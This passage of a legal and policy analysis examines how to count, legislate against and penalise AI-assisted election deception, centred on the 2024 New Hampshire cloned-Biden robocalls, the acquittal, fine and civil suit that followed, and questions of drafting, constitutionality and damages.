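The MIT AI Incident Tracker goes further and scores the severity of the database's incidents. A language model reads the reports on each incident and rates 13 kinds of harm on five levels, from Negligible to Catastrophic. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* has a rule for missing information: "Negligible includes incidents with no reported harm of that type." If nobody can find out whether a deception led to any lost votes, and so nobody reports any, it will probably get the same score for that harm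 as an incident that had nothing to do with voting.

This is reasonable for most of the 13 categories, since a biased hiring tool does no damage to the environment. For deception, though, it gives unknown harm the lowest score on the scale. The tracker's users can sort incidents by malicious actors from most to least severe, and a campaign with an unmeasurable effect would tend to come last or drop out of the list. The scale also rates incidents one at a time. If each of the 90 deployed attempts changed five votes, they would change 450 in total, but no single incident would look serious.

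An older labelling scheme, the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0*, kept "unclear/unknown" as a separate severity level. Of 99 labelled incidents, 46 were negligible, 37 were minor, moderate or severe, and 16 were unclear. If those 16 had no reported harm, the tracker's rule would count them as negligible, raising the negligible share from 46 to 63 percent.

The rule can also distort trends. An earlier page of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, reported that harm from toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer "negligible" classifications each year. The harm may have become more severe, but fuller descriptions of it by journalists would also have led to fewer "negligible" classifications.

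The tracker's developers tell readers to treat trends as indicative only. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot checks that the model's severity rating was one or two points away from a human's for about 20 percent of incidents. The team now reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as the experts agree with each other. The original tool also separately rated whether the reports on each incident contained enough information. That rating could solve the problem if it appeared beside the severity score wherever people sort or add the scores.

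Another approach is to rank harms instead of assigning them precise amounts. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of harm based on ordinal severity, with ranks such as "minor" and "severe", so nobody has to decide how many times worse one harm is than another. Ranks help when an editor knows roughly how bad something was, but the editor does not know whether the false polling date belongs at the bottom or near the top.

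### Looking harder and looking worse

Two developers might each face 2,000 attempts a year, but the first puts more effort into detection and finds 1,600 of them, while the second finds 200. If a newspaper treats recorded attempts as harm, the first company looks eight times as dangerous as the second. If the first company advertises that it "stopped 1,600 attacks", the same difference in detection effort makes it look eight times as protective.

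Executives who expect the total to make a bad headline have a reason to search less hard for attempts, in addition to the worry that plaintiffs could obtain the records. If they expect a good headline, they have a reason to count generously, for example by treating twenty rewordings of a refused request as twenty attacks. The share of attempts blocked is especially easy to inflate this way, because every trivial refusal they count raises it.

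Police figures show how much recording alone can change a total. According to *How effectively do police record crime*, by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, forces recorded 80.5 percent of reported crime in 2014 and 94.8 percent in 2025. If the public had reported a million crimes in each of those years, the police total would have risen by 143,000, or 18 percent, without any extra crime. The public can know this because inspectors check the forces' records, which nobody does for AI developers' misuse reports. The Office for Statistics Regulation describes a programme that began after a 2014 inspection found substantial under-reporting, and that inspects each force roughly every three to five years.

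An outside auditor could do something similar by planting attempts. Suppose that each year testers send the developer in the first example 200 requests of the kind that real operators make. Staff recognise 80 of them (40 percent) in the first year and 160 (80 percent) in the second. Dividing each year's blocked attempts by that year's rate gives 2,250 both times (900 / 0.4 and 1,800 / 0.8), so the apparent doubling disappears. Real operators are probably harder to recognise than testers, so 2,250 would be too low, but the comparison between years would still hold if the gap stayed about the same.

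Another check is to survey the people targeted. The crime survey for England and Wales interviews roughly 31,000 people a year about crimes they have experienced. The Office for National Statistics' *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026) calls the survey a better guide to long-term trends than police figures for the crimes it covers, because changes in reporting and police recording do not affect it. An election office could similarly ask a random sample of voters whether they had received a message with the wrong polling date. The answers would not depend on which developers looked for misuse. But a survey would miss blocked attempts and deceptions that people never notice, such as a fake persona in a comment thread.

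### Rules for publishing totals

Anyone who publishes figures on AI misuse can avoid most of these errors by following a few rules.

1. Give blocked attempts, deployed attempts and documented harms separate lines, and do not add them into a grand total. In the example, the lines would read 900, 90 and 10.
2. Define the unit. Count one operator's rewordings of the same request as one attempt, and one campaign as one campaign however many posts it had.
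3. Give unknown effects their own line, and keep "not investigated" apart from "unmeasurable". Never enter an unknown effect as zero, as one or as "negligible".
4. Describe the search, including how many conversations the software scanned, how many flags people reviewed and how many planted attempts they caught.
5. When the search changes, apply the old method to the new data for one period and publish both results. The developer in the example would have reported 900 blocked attempts under the old method and 1,800 under the new one.
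6. Give a denominator with any rate, and name what the rate leaves out, as banks should when they quote the 70p.
7. Publish an expected-harm sum only with the range of probabilities, the reason for choosing it and the number of attempts it applies to. If no past cases support the range, leave the sum out.
8. Remove duplicates before adding sources together. Britain's previous fraud reporting system did not remove the overlap between its own reports and those from the industry bodies Cifas and UK Finance, according to the ONS. OpenAI and Meta both acted against the International Burke Institute, and a total that adds their reports should still show one operation.

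## Writing election laws that do not require proof of lost votes

A published total can list unknown effects separately, but a legislator writing an election offence has to choose whether to define it by its outcome or by the conduct. Several thousand phone calls made in New Hampshire in January 2024 with an AI imitation of President Biden's voice show why the choice matters. A criminal jury, a federal agency and a federal court have each judged the calls.

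### The calls

Steve Kramer, a political consultant with decades of campaign experience, wrote the script. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the agency that regulates American telephone services, reports that he emailed it at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January to a New Orleans magician who knew how to use voice-cloning software. The magician sent back two versions of the recording at 10:13, and Kramer's father paid him $150.

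In the recording, the fake Biden complained that Republicans were pushing Democrats to take part in the coming primary. "What a bunch of malarkey," he said, using one of the president's favourite words. He told listeners to "save your vote for the November election", because their votes would make a difference in November, "not this Tuesday". Voting in the primary does not stop anyone from voting in November.

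Kramer gave a list of likely Democratic primary voters to Voice Broadcasting, a company that plays recorded messages to lists of phone numbers. He told the company to display the number of Kathy Sullivan, a former chair of the state Democratic Party, as the caller ID. By 7:12 on Sunday evening, two days before the primary, the company had placed 9,581 calls. Sullivan was at dinner when strangers began calling her, and she spent the rest of the evening and all of Monday correcting the message.

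Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed to Biden's easy win as a write-in candidate, according to *Fake AI-generated Biden robocalls orchestrator faces $6m fine and criminal charges* (Ramer and Swenson, 2024). The win is poor evidence for his denial, since a candidate can win easily while hundreds of supporters stay at home.

Even with an ideal comparison group, a study of 9,581 recipients could not have reliably detected a loss of fewer than about 190 votes. Neither the FCC nor the federal court that later ruled on the calls estimated how many votes were lost because of them.

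### Twenty-two charges and an acquittal

In May 2024 New Hampshire announced 13 felony charges of voter suppression and 13 misdemeanour charges of impersonating a candidate. Eleven of each went to a single trial, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*.

The New Hampshire General Court's *Bribing; Intimidation; Suppression*, the felony law, covers anyone "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" using false or misleading information. Prosecutors therefore had to prove what Kramer knew and was trying to do, but not that he had stopped anyone from voting. Each felony count carried up to seven years in prison. For the misdemeanours, which carried up to a year each, they had to prove that he had falsely represented himself as a candidate, personally or through somebody else.

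Ramer (2025), in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges*, reports the defence's arguments. Kramer testified that he had wanted to warn about unregulated AI, and called it "my one good deed this year". His lawyers said the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the Democratic National Committee had not sanctioned it, so the voter-suppression law did not apply. They also said he could not have impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden had not declared his candidacy in that primary.

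In June 2025 the jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts. Ramer infers that the jurors "apparently agreed" with the defence, but a not guilty verdict doesn't include reasons. Any of these arguments, or a general doubt about the proof, could explain the acquittal.

Because the law did not require a lost vote, the arguments that Ramer reports were about Kramer's purpose, what counts as an election and who counts as a candidate, not how many people had voted. A legislature can define elections and candidates clearly in advance. Purpose is harder to settle, and the FCC's evidence on it is mixed. Kramer told investigators that he picked Sullivan's number because he knew she "would blow it up", which is consistent with wanting publicity. But he also wanted a local number so that people would answer, sent the magician a link to an early news story with the word "shhhhhhh", and admitted his role only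 after the magician had gone public a month later.

### The fine and the phone companies

The FCC acted under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans displaying misleading caller information "with the intent to defraud, cause harm, or wrongfully obtain anything of value". Civil fraud ordinarily has five elements: a statement is false, it concerns something material, the speaker knows it is false, the speaker intends to deceive, and somebody acts on it. The FCC held that the Act requires only the first four, "not a successful result", so it did not need to find a voter who had believed the call.

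It set the fine at $1,000 per call, doubled that because of the circumstances, and applied the doubled rate to the 3,000 calls its staff had individually verified, for a total of $6 million. The same rate for all 9,581 calls would have come to about $19 million.

One reason the FCC gave for the doubling was "substantial harm". It explained that the calls aimed to deceive voters and "risked degrading" faith in elections, but an aim and a risk are not harms. Some incident databases make the same mistake. The harm the FCC did document was to Sullivan, who had to deal with a stream of calls from confused strangers. The FCC also cited the intent and gravity of the conduct, which could have justified the increase without any claim about voters.

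The Act also covers less than the fine suggests, because it punishes only the false phone number. If Kramer had displayed his own number, the FCC would have needed another rule, however false the recording was. For the same reason, the Act would not cover someone who texts the false polling date from his own phone.

Kramer did not contest the fine, but in 2025 he told the Associated Press that he would not pay it. The FCC can refer unpaid fines to the Justice Department for collection.

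The FCC also proposed a $2 million fine against Lingo Telecom, which had put the calls onto the phone network, for apparently breaking rules on verifying caller ID. Lingo said it had played no part in producing the calls and accused the agency of applying new rules retroactively. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million and agreed to vet its customers more thoroughly.

### Three voters who were not fooled

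The League of Women Voters, a non-partisan group that encourages voting, and three New Hampshire voters (James Fieseher, Nancy Marashio and Patricia Gingrich) sued Kramer and the companies in federal court. All three voters had received the call, recognised it as a fake and voted, so its effect on whether they voted was known to be zero.

They won anyway. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), by Magistrate Judge Talesha Saint-Marc, says that they "were still the victims of an unlawful attempt". She found for the plaintiffs on four claims:

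- Section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act bans attempts to "intimidate, threaten or coerce" people over voting.
- The Telephone Consumer Protection Act bans most calls to homes that use an artificial or prerecorded voice without consent.
- One New Hampshire law requires recorded political messages to say who is behind them and who paid.
- Another bans knowingly misrepresenting where a political call comes from.

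The telephone act provides $500 per violation, and each of the state laws provides $1,000. Saint-Marc tripled the $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly, so each voter was owed $7,500. The League, which said it had spent money correcting the message, received no damages but shared in a nationwide injunction that forbids Kramer to make similar calls. Judge Steven McAuliffe approved the damages and the injunction on 20 November 2025 in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025). The acquittal did not prevent this outcome, because it concerned different laws and civil plaintiffs need only show that their case is more likely true than not.

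The judgment has limits as a precedent. Kramer never appeared, so the court accepted the plaintiffs' allegations as true without a trial. Courts disagree about whether private people can sue under section 11(b), and Saint-Marc assumed without deciding that they can. The section also covers intimidation and coercion rather than lying. Kramer's call could count as coercive because it implied that people who voted on Tuesday would lose something in November, but a text that only gives the wrong voting day contains no such threat.

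The Coolidge Reagan Foundation (2024), which opposed the suit, made a broader version of this objection. It argued that the plaintiffs were using a law meant to stop racist political violence to attack their opponents' political expression. The law's history is a reason to read the section carefully, but the foundation's description fits this case badly. Kramer had presented his own words as the president's, and he was not being sued for an opinion about the primary.

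The three companies left the case before trial. The plaintiffs agreed to dismiss Lingo, and Voice Broadcasting and its sister company, Life Corporation, accepted a court-approved plan to prevent similar calls, according to the League of Women Voters.

| Proceeding | What the accuser had to show | Did a lost vote matter? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter suppression, 11 counts | A knowing attempt to deter voting with false or misleading information | No | Acquittal |
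| Impersonating a candidate, 11 counts | A false claim to be a candidate | No | Acquittal |
| FCC against Kramer | Misleading caller ID, with intent to defraud or cause harm | No | $6 million fine, which he says he will not pay |
| FCC against Lingo | A breach of caller ID rules | No | Settlement for $1 million |
| League and voters against Kramer | An attempt to intimidate, an artificial voice, and a concealed and false origin | No | $22,500 and an injunction |
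| League and voters against the companies | Nothing, because the claims never reached trial | No | Lingo dismissed, and a compliance plan for the other two |

Only Lingo agreed to pay anything, and it had neither written the message nor chosen the recipients.

### The words that decide a case

Legislators can base an election offence on what the speaker knew or intended, or on the effect the words were likely to have or actually had, and a single verb in the law often determines which.

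The older of Minnesota's two laws on false voting information, published by the Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes as *Deceptive Practices in Elections*, makes it illegal to "knowingly deceive another person" about the time, place or manner of an election, or about who may vote, with the intent to prevent that person from voting. It does not require a lost vote. But because "deceive" ordinarily implies that somebody believed the lie, a defence lawyer could argue that the prosecutor must produce a voter who did, and that the three New Hampshire voters would not qualify.

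The newer law, *Intimidation and Interference with the Voting Process; Penalties* (Minnesota Office of the Revisor of Statutes), does not require proof of lost votes. A person commits the offence as soon as they "cause information to be transmitted" within 60 days of an election, if they know the information is materially false and intend it to impede or prevent voting.

Courts could still require proof of harm when deciding who may sue. The newer law lets the attorney general, a county attorney or "any person injured" bring a civil case. It is unclear whether someone who saw through the lie and voted counts as injured. In New Hampshire, where the two state laws also refer to an injured person, the federal court awarded damages to three such people, but no one appeared in court to oppose them.

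The same Minnesota law treats intimidation differently. In a civil case, the plaintiff must show that the conduct would make a reasonable person feel intimidated, but need not show that the defendant intended to intimidate. This test of likely effect works adequately for threats, because a court can judge from the words and the setting whether they would frighten people. It would work badly for lies, since nobody knows what share of reasonable people would believe a text message giving the wrong election date.

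Members of Congress have repeatedly introduced the Deceptive Practices and Voter Intimidation Prevention Act, a federal bill with wording close to Minnesota's newer law. The 2021 version covers a person who knows that voting information is materially false and has "the intent to impede or prevent another person from exercising the right to vote". Unlike Minnesota's law, it also covers producing such information with the intent that somebody communicate it. A user who gets a false notice from a chatbot and intends to send it could break such a law before taking any steps to do so.

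Laws on election deepfakes differ because they focus on the fake content rather than on voting. According to FindLaw, Minnesota's law covers people who knowingly or recklessly share a deepfake of a candidate during a 90-day window, if the content is meant to influence an election. California's AB 2839, which a court has blocked, covered deceptive audio or video "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in an election's outcome.

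| Law | Operative words | What it turns on | False polling date by text | Kramer's call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Hampshire, voter suppression | "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter" | Knowledge and intent | Covered | Charged, acquitted |
| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | "attempt to intimidate, threaten or coerce" | The attempt, or the intimidation itself | Doubtful, because there is no threat | Covered, by default judgment |
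| Minnesota, older law | "knowingly deceive another person" | Knowledge and intent, and perhaps that somebody believed it | Covered if somebody believed it | Arguable |
| Minnesota, newer law | "intends to impede or prevent" and "knows to be materially false" | Knowledge and intent | Covered within 60 days | Arguable |
| Federal bill | "intent to impede or prevent" | Knowledge and intent | Covered within 60 days | Arguable |
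| Minnesota, deepfakes | Titled "Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence an Election" | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent | Not covered | Probably covered |
| California, AB 2839 (blocked) | "reasonably likely" | Likelihood of effect | Not covered, because it is neither audio nor video | Probably covered |

Kramer's call is marked "arguable" because the recording never gave a wrong date or place. The FCC read "save your vote" as a false claim that people could not vote in both elections. A defence lawyer could call it bad tactical advice, which people are free to give. The clearest lie in the call was about who was speaking, which rules about polling dates do not cover.

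### The constitutional objection

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim to hold the Medal of Honor, as a member of a California water board had done. Justice Kennedy, writing for four justices, rejected the idea that speech loses First Amendment protection just because it is false. Justice Breyer, writing for himself and one other justice, agreed that the law was invalid and noted that laws against lying usually require proof of injury or apply only where harm is especially likely.

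Opponents of election-lie laws build on this, arguing that fraud and defamation require a victim and that a law without that requirement lets the government punish words because it disapproves of them. They see political speech as the worst place to allow this, since prosecutors are often elected and a charge brought a week before the vote can damage a campaign more than the lie did. Breyer himself warned that prosecution is particularly dangerous in politics.

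This objection is serious but weaker than it seems. Kennedy's opinion accepts that the state may punish perjury and the impersonation of government officials, and a witness commits perjury even if no juror believes the testimony. Fraud requires a victim in civil suits for damages, but not under the main federal criminal statutes. In *Neder v. United States* (1999), the Supreme Court said that prosecutors under the federal fraud statutes need not prove that anyone relied on the lie or suffered a loss from it. Breyer's alternative to proof of injury is a context in which harm is especially likely, and sending voters a false polling date two days before an election fits that description well.

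The Court has also come close to answering the question directly. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), it struck down a ban on political clothing at polling places, but the majority said in a footnote that it did not doubt that a state may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". The majority wrote "intended" and did not add a condition that anyone be misled. Lower courts need not follow the remark, because the case was about T-shirts and badges, and the Second Circuit left the matter open when it reversed Douglass Mackey's conviction.

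### The deepfake laws in court

Laws against deepfakes of candidates have done much worse in court. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), makers of political satire, including Christopher Kohls and the website The Babylon Bee, challenged California's AB 2839 in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. Judge John Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, citing evidence that included the Biden robocalls. But a law that restricts political speech by its content must also use the least restrictive means available, and he found that AB 2839 did not.

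Three of his criticisms matter to anyone drafting such a law. AB 2839 punished fakes that could hurt a candidate but not fakes that could help one, which favours one side of an argument. Any recipient could sue, even over a reposted video, so a candidate's supporters could use lawsuits to burden critics. He also considered the "reasonably likely" to cause harm standard speculative, because it let the state stop speech before it had hurt anyone.

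Mendez then suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover only false speech that "actually causes voter interference, coercion, or intimidation". Such a law would be almost useless against a mass message, because nobody could prove the interference. Another would cover demonstrably false statements about matters "like the time, date, place, or manner of voting", and would need no proof of effect. He cited the law professor Eugene Volokh, who thinks that lies about campaigns and officials should be immune, but that a narrow ban on lies about election procedures might pose fewer problems.

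Mendez also entered judgment against a companion law, AB 2655, which required online platforms to remove such content. The Washington Times (2025) reported that this ruling was based on Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what users post. California appealed the ruling on AB 2839 to the Ninth Circuit, where the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (2026) filed a brief against the state in March. In July, MPR News (2026) still described much of the law as blocked.

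Minnesota's deepfake law remains in force after two rulings that did not decide whether it is constitutional. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit refused to suspend the law while a lawsuit continues, because one challenger, the state legislator Mary Franson, had waited 16 months before asking, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). X Corp., the owner of the social network X, lost an early attempt to block the law in December 2025 because it had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld (2025) reports in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*. By September 2026 the state was asking the judge to throw out X's amended complaint on similar grounds.

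Susan Watters, a federal judge in Montana, did rule on the First Amendment question that month. She sided with a political action committee accused of breaking a new state law on election deepfakes, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*.

### Why a false date is easier to ban than a false claim about a candidate

A court can check a polling date without taking sides, because the county publishes it and both parties agree on it. To decide whether a candidate "wants to abolish the police", a judge would have to choose between rival interpretations of the candidate's statements, probably during the campaign. Even a plainly fabricated video may make a fair comment, as in satire.

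A ban on false election dates also burdens honest speakers very little, because the date is not open to good-faith dispute and anyone in doubt can look it up. A ban on harmful fakes of candidates burdens them more, because it leaves cartoonists unsure whether a reasonable person will recognize their work as a joke.

A candidate can answer a lie with help from campaign staff and reporters, but a voter who believes the wrong election date does not learn of the error until the polls have closed. That voter loses the chance to vote at all, whereas a lie about a candidate may change how somebody votes. States can prevent the loss of a vote without deciding which arguments ought to persuade people.

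The boundary is not always clear. Election rules change, sometimes by court order a few days before the vote, so a true statement about postal ballots can become false overnight. Some messages can keep people at home without misstating a rule, such as a claim that the queues are six hours long or that a candidate has died. Kramer's call is another hard case, and a legislature that wants to cover it should write a separate rule against impersonation rather than stretch the definition of false voting information.

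### A drafting checklist

A clause like this would avoid most of the problems described above: "No person shall send, or cause another to send, information about when, where or how to vote, or who may vote, that the person knows to be false, with the intent to keep anyone from voting." It covers the ten thousand texts as soon as they go out. It does not cover the campaign volunteer who misread the calendar and did not know the date was wrong, or the teacher who shows a class a fake notice without intending to keep anyone from voting.

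1. Make the offence turn on sending the message. Avoid "deceive", "mislead" and "prevent" as the main verb unless the words "attempt to" come before them, because each may require a voter who believed the lie or stayed at home.
2. Require both knowledge that the information is false and intent to keep somebody from voting. Recklessness would cover careless campaigns, but it would also frighten volunteers.
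3. List the facts the law covers, such as dates, places, methods and eligibility. Judge them by the official rules in force when the sender acted.
4. Leave out "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate or to undermine confidence. Those phrases ask a court to guess at an effect that nobody can measure.
5. Apply the law equally to messages that help and hurt each side.
6. Deal with impersonation in its own section. Cover an imitated voice or a false caller ID whether or not the message gives a name, and include people who hold office but are not on the ballot.
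7. Define "election" to include any primary that the state runs, even if a national party refuses to recognise it.
8. Do not limit the ban to AI, because a sender can write the wrong date without it.
9. If the law has a time limit, start it before the first postal ballots go out. Sixty days will usually be enough.
10. Say who may sue, and whether a person who received the message but still voted counts as injured. Do not let every recipient of a reposted message claim damages.
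11. Decide whether to punish preparation. The federal bill would reach someone who has only produced the notice, which allows earlier intervention but leaves the case resting almost entirely on proof of intent. Ordinary attempt law is the safer choice.
12. Provide for a correction as well as a case. Minnesota's older law requires an election official who receives a report of a false notice to give the person accurate information, which can still save a vote when a prosecution cannot.

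## Setting penalties and damages when no loss can be proved

A well-drafted election law can make someone who sends voters a false polling date liable without proof that anyone missed the election, but somebody still has to decide how much the sender pays and who receives the money. Civil courts normally base both decisions on the loss. A careless driver who does $3,000 of damage to a parked car owes its owner $3,000, but a driver who narrowly misses the car owes nothing, because negligence law compensates for damage and there was none.

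This rule usually applies to deliberate lies too. The traditional civil claim against a liar who costs someone money is the tort of deceit. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's explanation that deceit, like most torts, "sounded in damage", meaning that it existed to compensate for economic loss. If a fraudster clones the voice of a company's director and tells a clerk to wire $100,000, but the clerk recognises the trick and hangs up, the company usually cannot recover anything from the fraudster in negligence or deceit.

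### The letter in the desk drawer

Legislators can provide for statutory damages when no loss can be proved, but plaintiffs in US federal courts must still have suffered some harm. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had marked thousands of law-abiding people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. A class of 8,185 people sued, and the jury awarded each $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in total.

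The Court held, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 class members could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had not sent the other 6,332 members' reports to other businesses. The majority compared keeping those alerts in TransUnion's own files to writing a defamatory letter and storing it in a desk drawer.

A blocked attempt is very similar to that letter. If a chatbot refuses to write the false notice, or the user never sends it, nobody on the phone list can sue for damages in federal court, even if Congress has passed a law entitling each of them to $1,000. The majority, quoting a lower court, wrote that Congress may not "simply enact an injury into existence". The four dissenters thought Congress should decide which misdeeds deserve redress.

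The majority also imagined a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver and arrives safely. Because the risk came to nothing, she has no claim for damages unless being at risk harmed her in some other way. The Court did not decide whether distress at learning of the danger would be enough. Federal courts that award damages have in effect sided with Bowen against Finkelstein on whether risk is itself a harm. A recipient who read the false date and voted on Tuesday is in the same position as the woman in the car, at least with respect to her vote.

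She may still have a complaint about the message itself. The Court listed intrusion on a person's privacy among the intangible harms that qualify, and cited a case about unwanted text messages. Intrusion is probably the easiest way to defend the damages three New Hampshire voters won over the fake Biden call, which had not fooled them. But on that reasoning the damages compensate for the intrusion, and any unwanted advertisement would intrude just as much.

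The Court accepted that people can sometimes recover for harms that are hard to measure. A libel victim need not prove how much his reputation was worth, because the law presumes that publishing the libel hurt him. That doesn't help someone who received the false election date, because the law would have to presume that she lost her vote, and most recipients probably didn't.

The ruling concerns private plaintiffs, so a government agency can still collect a civil penalty without finding a victim. A private plaintiff who faces a sufficiently "imminent and substantial" risk can still seek an injunction. If a voter learns on Sunday that the sender has scheduled more texts for Monday, and some law gives her a claim, a federal judge can order him to stop. After the election, she cannot get damages for having faced the risk.

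### Fraud that costs nobody anything

Prosecutors have a much stronger tool when the liar wants money. The US wire fraud statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by false pretences using phone, text or internet communications that cross state lines, and allows up to twenty years in prison. *Neder* does not require the victim to have lost anything, and under *Fraud Offenses*, the model jury instructions of the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, the defendant need not have gained anything either. An attempt carries the same maximum penalty as the completed offence. If the call to the clerk crossed a state line, the fraudster therefore committed a serious federal crime even though the company kept its money.

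In May 2025 the Supreme Court went further and upheld fraud convictions in a case where the victim had suffered no net loss. According to the Congressional Research Service, Stamatios Kousisis and his company won painting contracts in Philadelphia by promising to buy supplies from a small business owned by disadvantaged people, but that business only passed invoices along. The victim, Pennsylvania's transport department, was satisfied with the painting, and the company made over $20 million. All nine justices agreed that the convictions should stand, and the majority held that the fraud is complete once a material lie has induced someone to part with money or property.

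Justice Gorsuch warned that, under the majority's approach, a babysitter who lies about her criminal record, takes excellent care of the children and gets paid could face federal fraud charges. The majority replied that the lie must be *material*, roughly that it must matter to the decision. But it did not choose between a test of what a reasonable person would care about and a stricter test of what goes to the essence of the bargain, so it remains unclear how many harmless lies the statute covers.

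The false polling date falls outside the statute for a different reason. Its sender isn't after money or property. In 2020 the Supreme Court reversed the convictions of officials who had caused four mornings of gridlock in Fort Lee, New Jersey, to punish its mayor for not endorsing the governor. They had lied and done real damage, but they had not schemed to take money or property. An influence operation meant only to change opinions also falls outside the statute.

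Fraud law also has a way to set a sentence when nobody lost anything. Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendment 827*, in effect since November 2024, defines loss as the greater of actual and intended loss. Intended loss includes harm that could not have happened, such as the money a fraudster hoped to take from an undercover agent. The Commission wrote this into the guideline because the Third Circuit had ruled in 2022 that "loss" meant actual loss. Judges in that region had been using intended loss to sentence about fifty people a year. Under the amendment, the fraudster who asked the clerk for $100,000 starts from the same loss figure as one who received it.

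This works because a fraudster usually has to ask for a particular sum. It would not work for voter suppression, even if the guideline applied, because the guideline counts only harm that is monetary or readily measurable in money. That excludes emotional distress and damaged reputations, and it would also exclude lost votes.

When a court cannot determine the loss, the same guideline lets it use the offender's gain instead, but only if there was a loss. The sender of the false date probably gained no money. A contractor paid to run an influence operation has a fee the court could take, but an offender who risks losing only his gains has little reason to stop. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, points out that if an act brings in $1,000 and the court estimates the gain at $950 and takes that amount, the offender keeps $50, however much harm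 he did.

### Rules based on likely effects

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, treats a practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the point is material. A point is material if it would probably affect what the consumer does about a product or service (FTC, 2016). The agency need not prove actual injury and can ask a federal court to stop the practice, according to a legal guide from the American advertisers' trade association (ANA, 2025).

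"Likely" is a workable standard for the FTC because it can show an advertisement to ordinary consumers and ask what they understood. The standard is riskier when the state applies it to political speech, which is partly why a federal judge rejected California's ban on deepfakes "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate. The FTC's test has little to do with elections, because a person who sends out a false polling date is not selling anything. It does cover a shop that uses a chatbot to write fake customer reviews, even if no one can find a customer who bought something because of them.

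The European Union has applied a similar standard to AI itself since 2 February 2025, as Radel-Cormann (2025), in *Prohibited AI practices*, reports. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* breaks the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
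3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Fines for prohibited AI practices can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Regulators can impose them without first finding a victim. The law firm Freshfields notes that the distorting effects need only be "likely" or "capable" of happening. DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports that the European Commission's guidelines don't require that any human intended to deceive anyone.

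A bad purpose can satisfy the third condition of Article 5, but the fourth still requires a regulator to predict how likely significant harm is. Even if a regulator expected the ten thousand texts to result in five lost votes, the article does not specify whether that is significant. It is also unclear whether a chatbot that writes one false sentence at a user's request is itself deploying a deceptive technique. A chatbot that phones voters and talks them out of voting would be a much clearer case, unless it used only honest arguments. The distortion must go beyond "lawful persuasion", according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

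This table applies each route to the cloned-voice call and to the false polling date.

| Route | What the accuser must show | Call to the clerk, who hangs up | Ten thousand texts, effect unmeasurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence or deceit | Damage | No claim | No claim, unless a particular voter can prove what she lost |
| Wire fraud | A scheme to get money or property by a material lie | Covered | Not covered |
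| FTC deception rule | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Statutory damages in federal court | A breach of a law that provides them, and a concrete injury | Possible, if some law covers the call | Possible, for the unwanted message |
| Injunction | An imminent and substantial risk | Only if the caller is likely to try again | Only before the election |
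| Civil penalty | Whatever conduct the law describes | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A deceptive AI technique and reasonably likely significant harm | Probably covered | Uncertain |

### Fining the act or fining the harm

Civil penalties are the most flexible of these tools because a legislature can attach one to almost any conduct. Shavell's analysis is a good starting point for setting the amount. Under *harm-based* liability, the offender pays for the full harm, but only if it occurs. Under *act-based* liability, he pays the expected harm (its size multiplied by its probability) whether or not it occurs. If an act has a 10 percent chance of doing $1,000 of damage, the act-based fine is $100. If enforcement is certain, the offender has the same incentive under both rules, because the act costs him $100 on average.

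Authorities catch only some offenders, so the fine has to make up for those who get away. Shavell's rule sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability that the authorities impose it. Suppose a successful cloned-voice call costs a company $100,000, one call in a hundred succeeds, and investigators identify one caller in five, whether or not the call succeeded.

- Expected harm of one call: $100,000 × 0.01 = $1,000
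- Act-based fine: $1,000 / 0.2 = $5,000
- Harm-based fine: $100,000 / 0.2 = $500,000

In theory, these fines deter equally, because the caller pays $1,000 on average under either rule. Under the act-based rule, he has a 20 percent chance of paying $5,000. Under the harm-based rule, he has a 0.2 percent chance (0.01 × 0.2) of paying $500,000.

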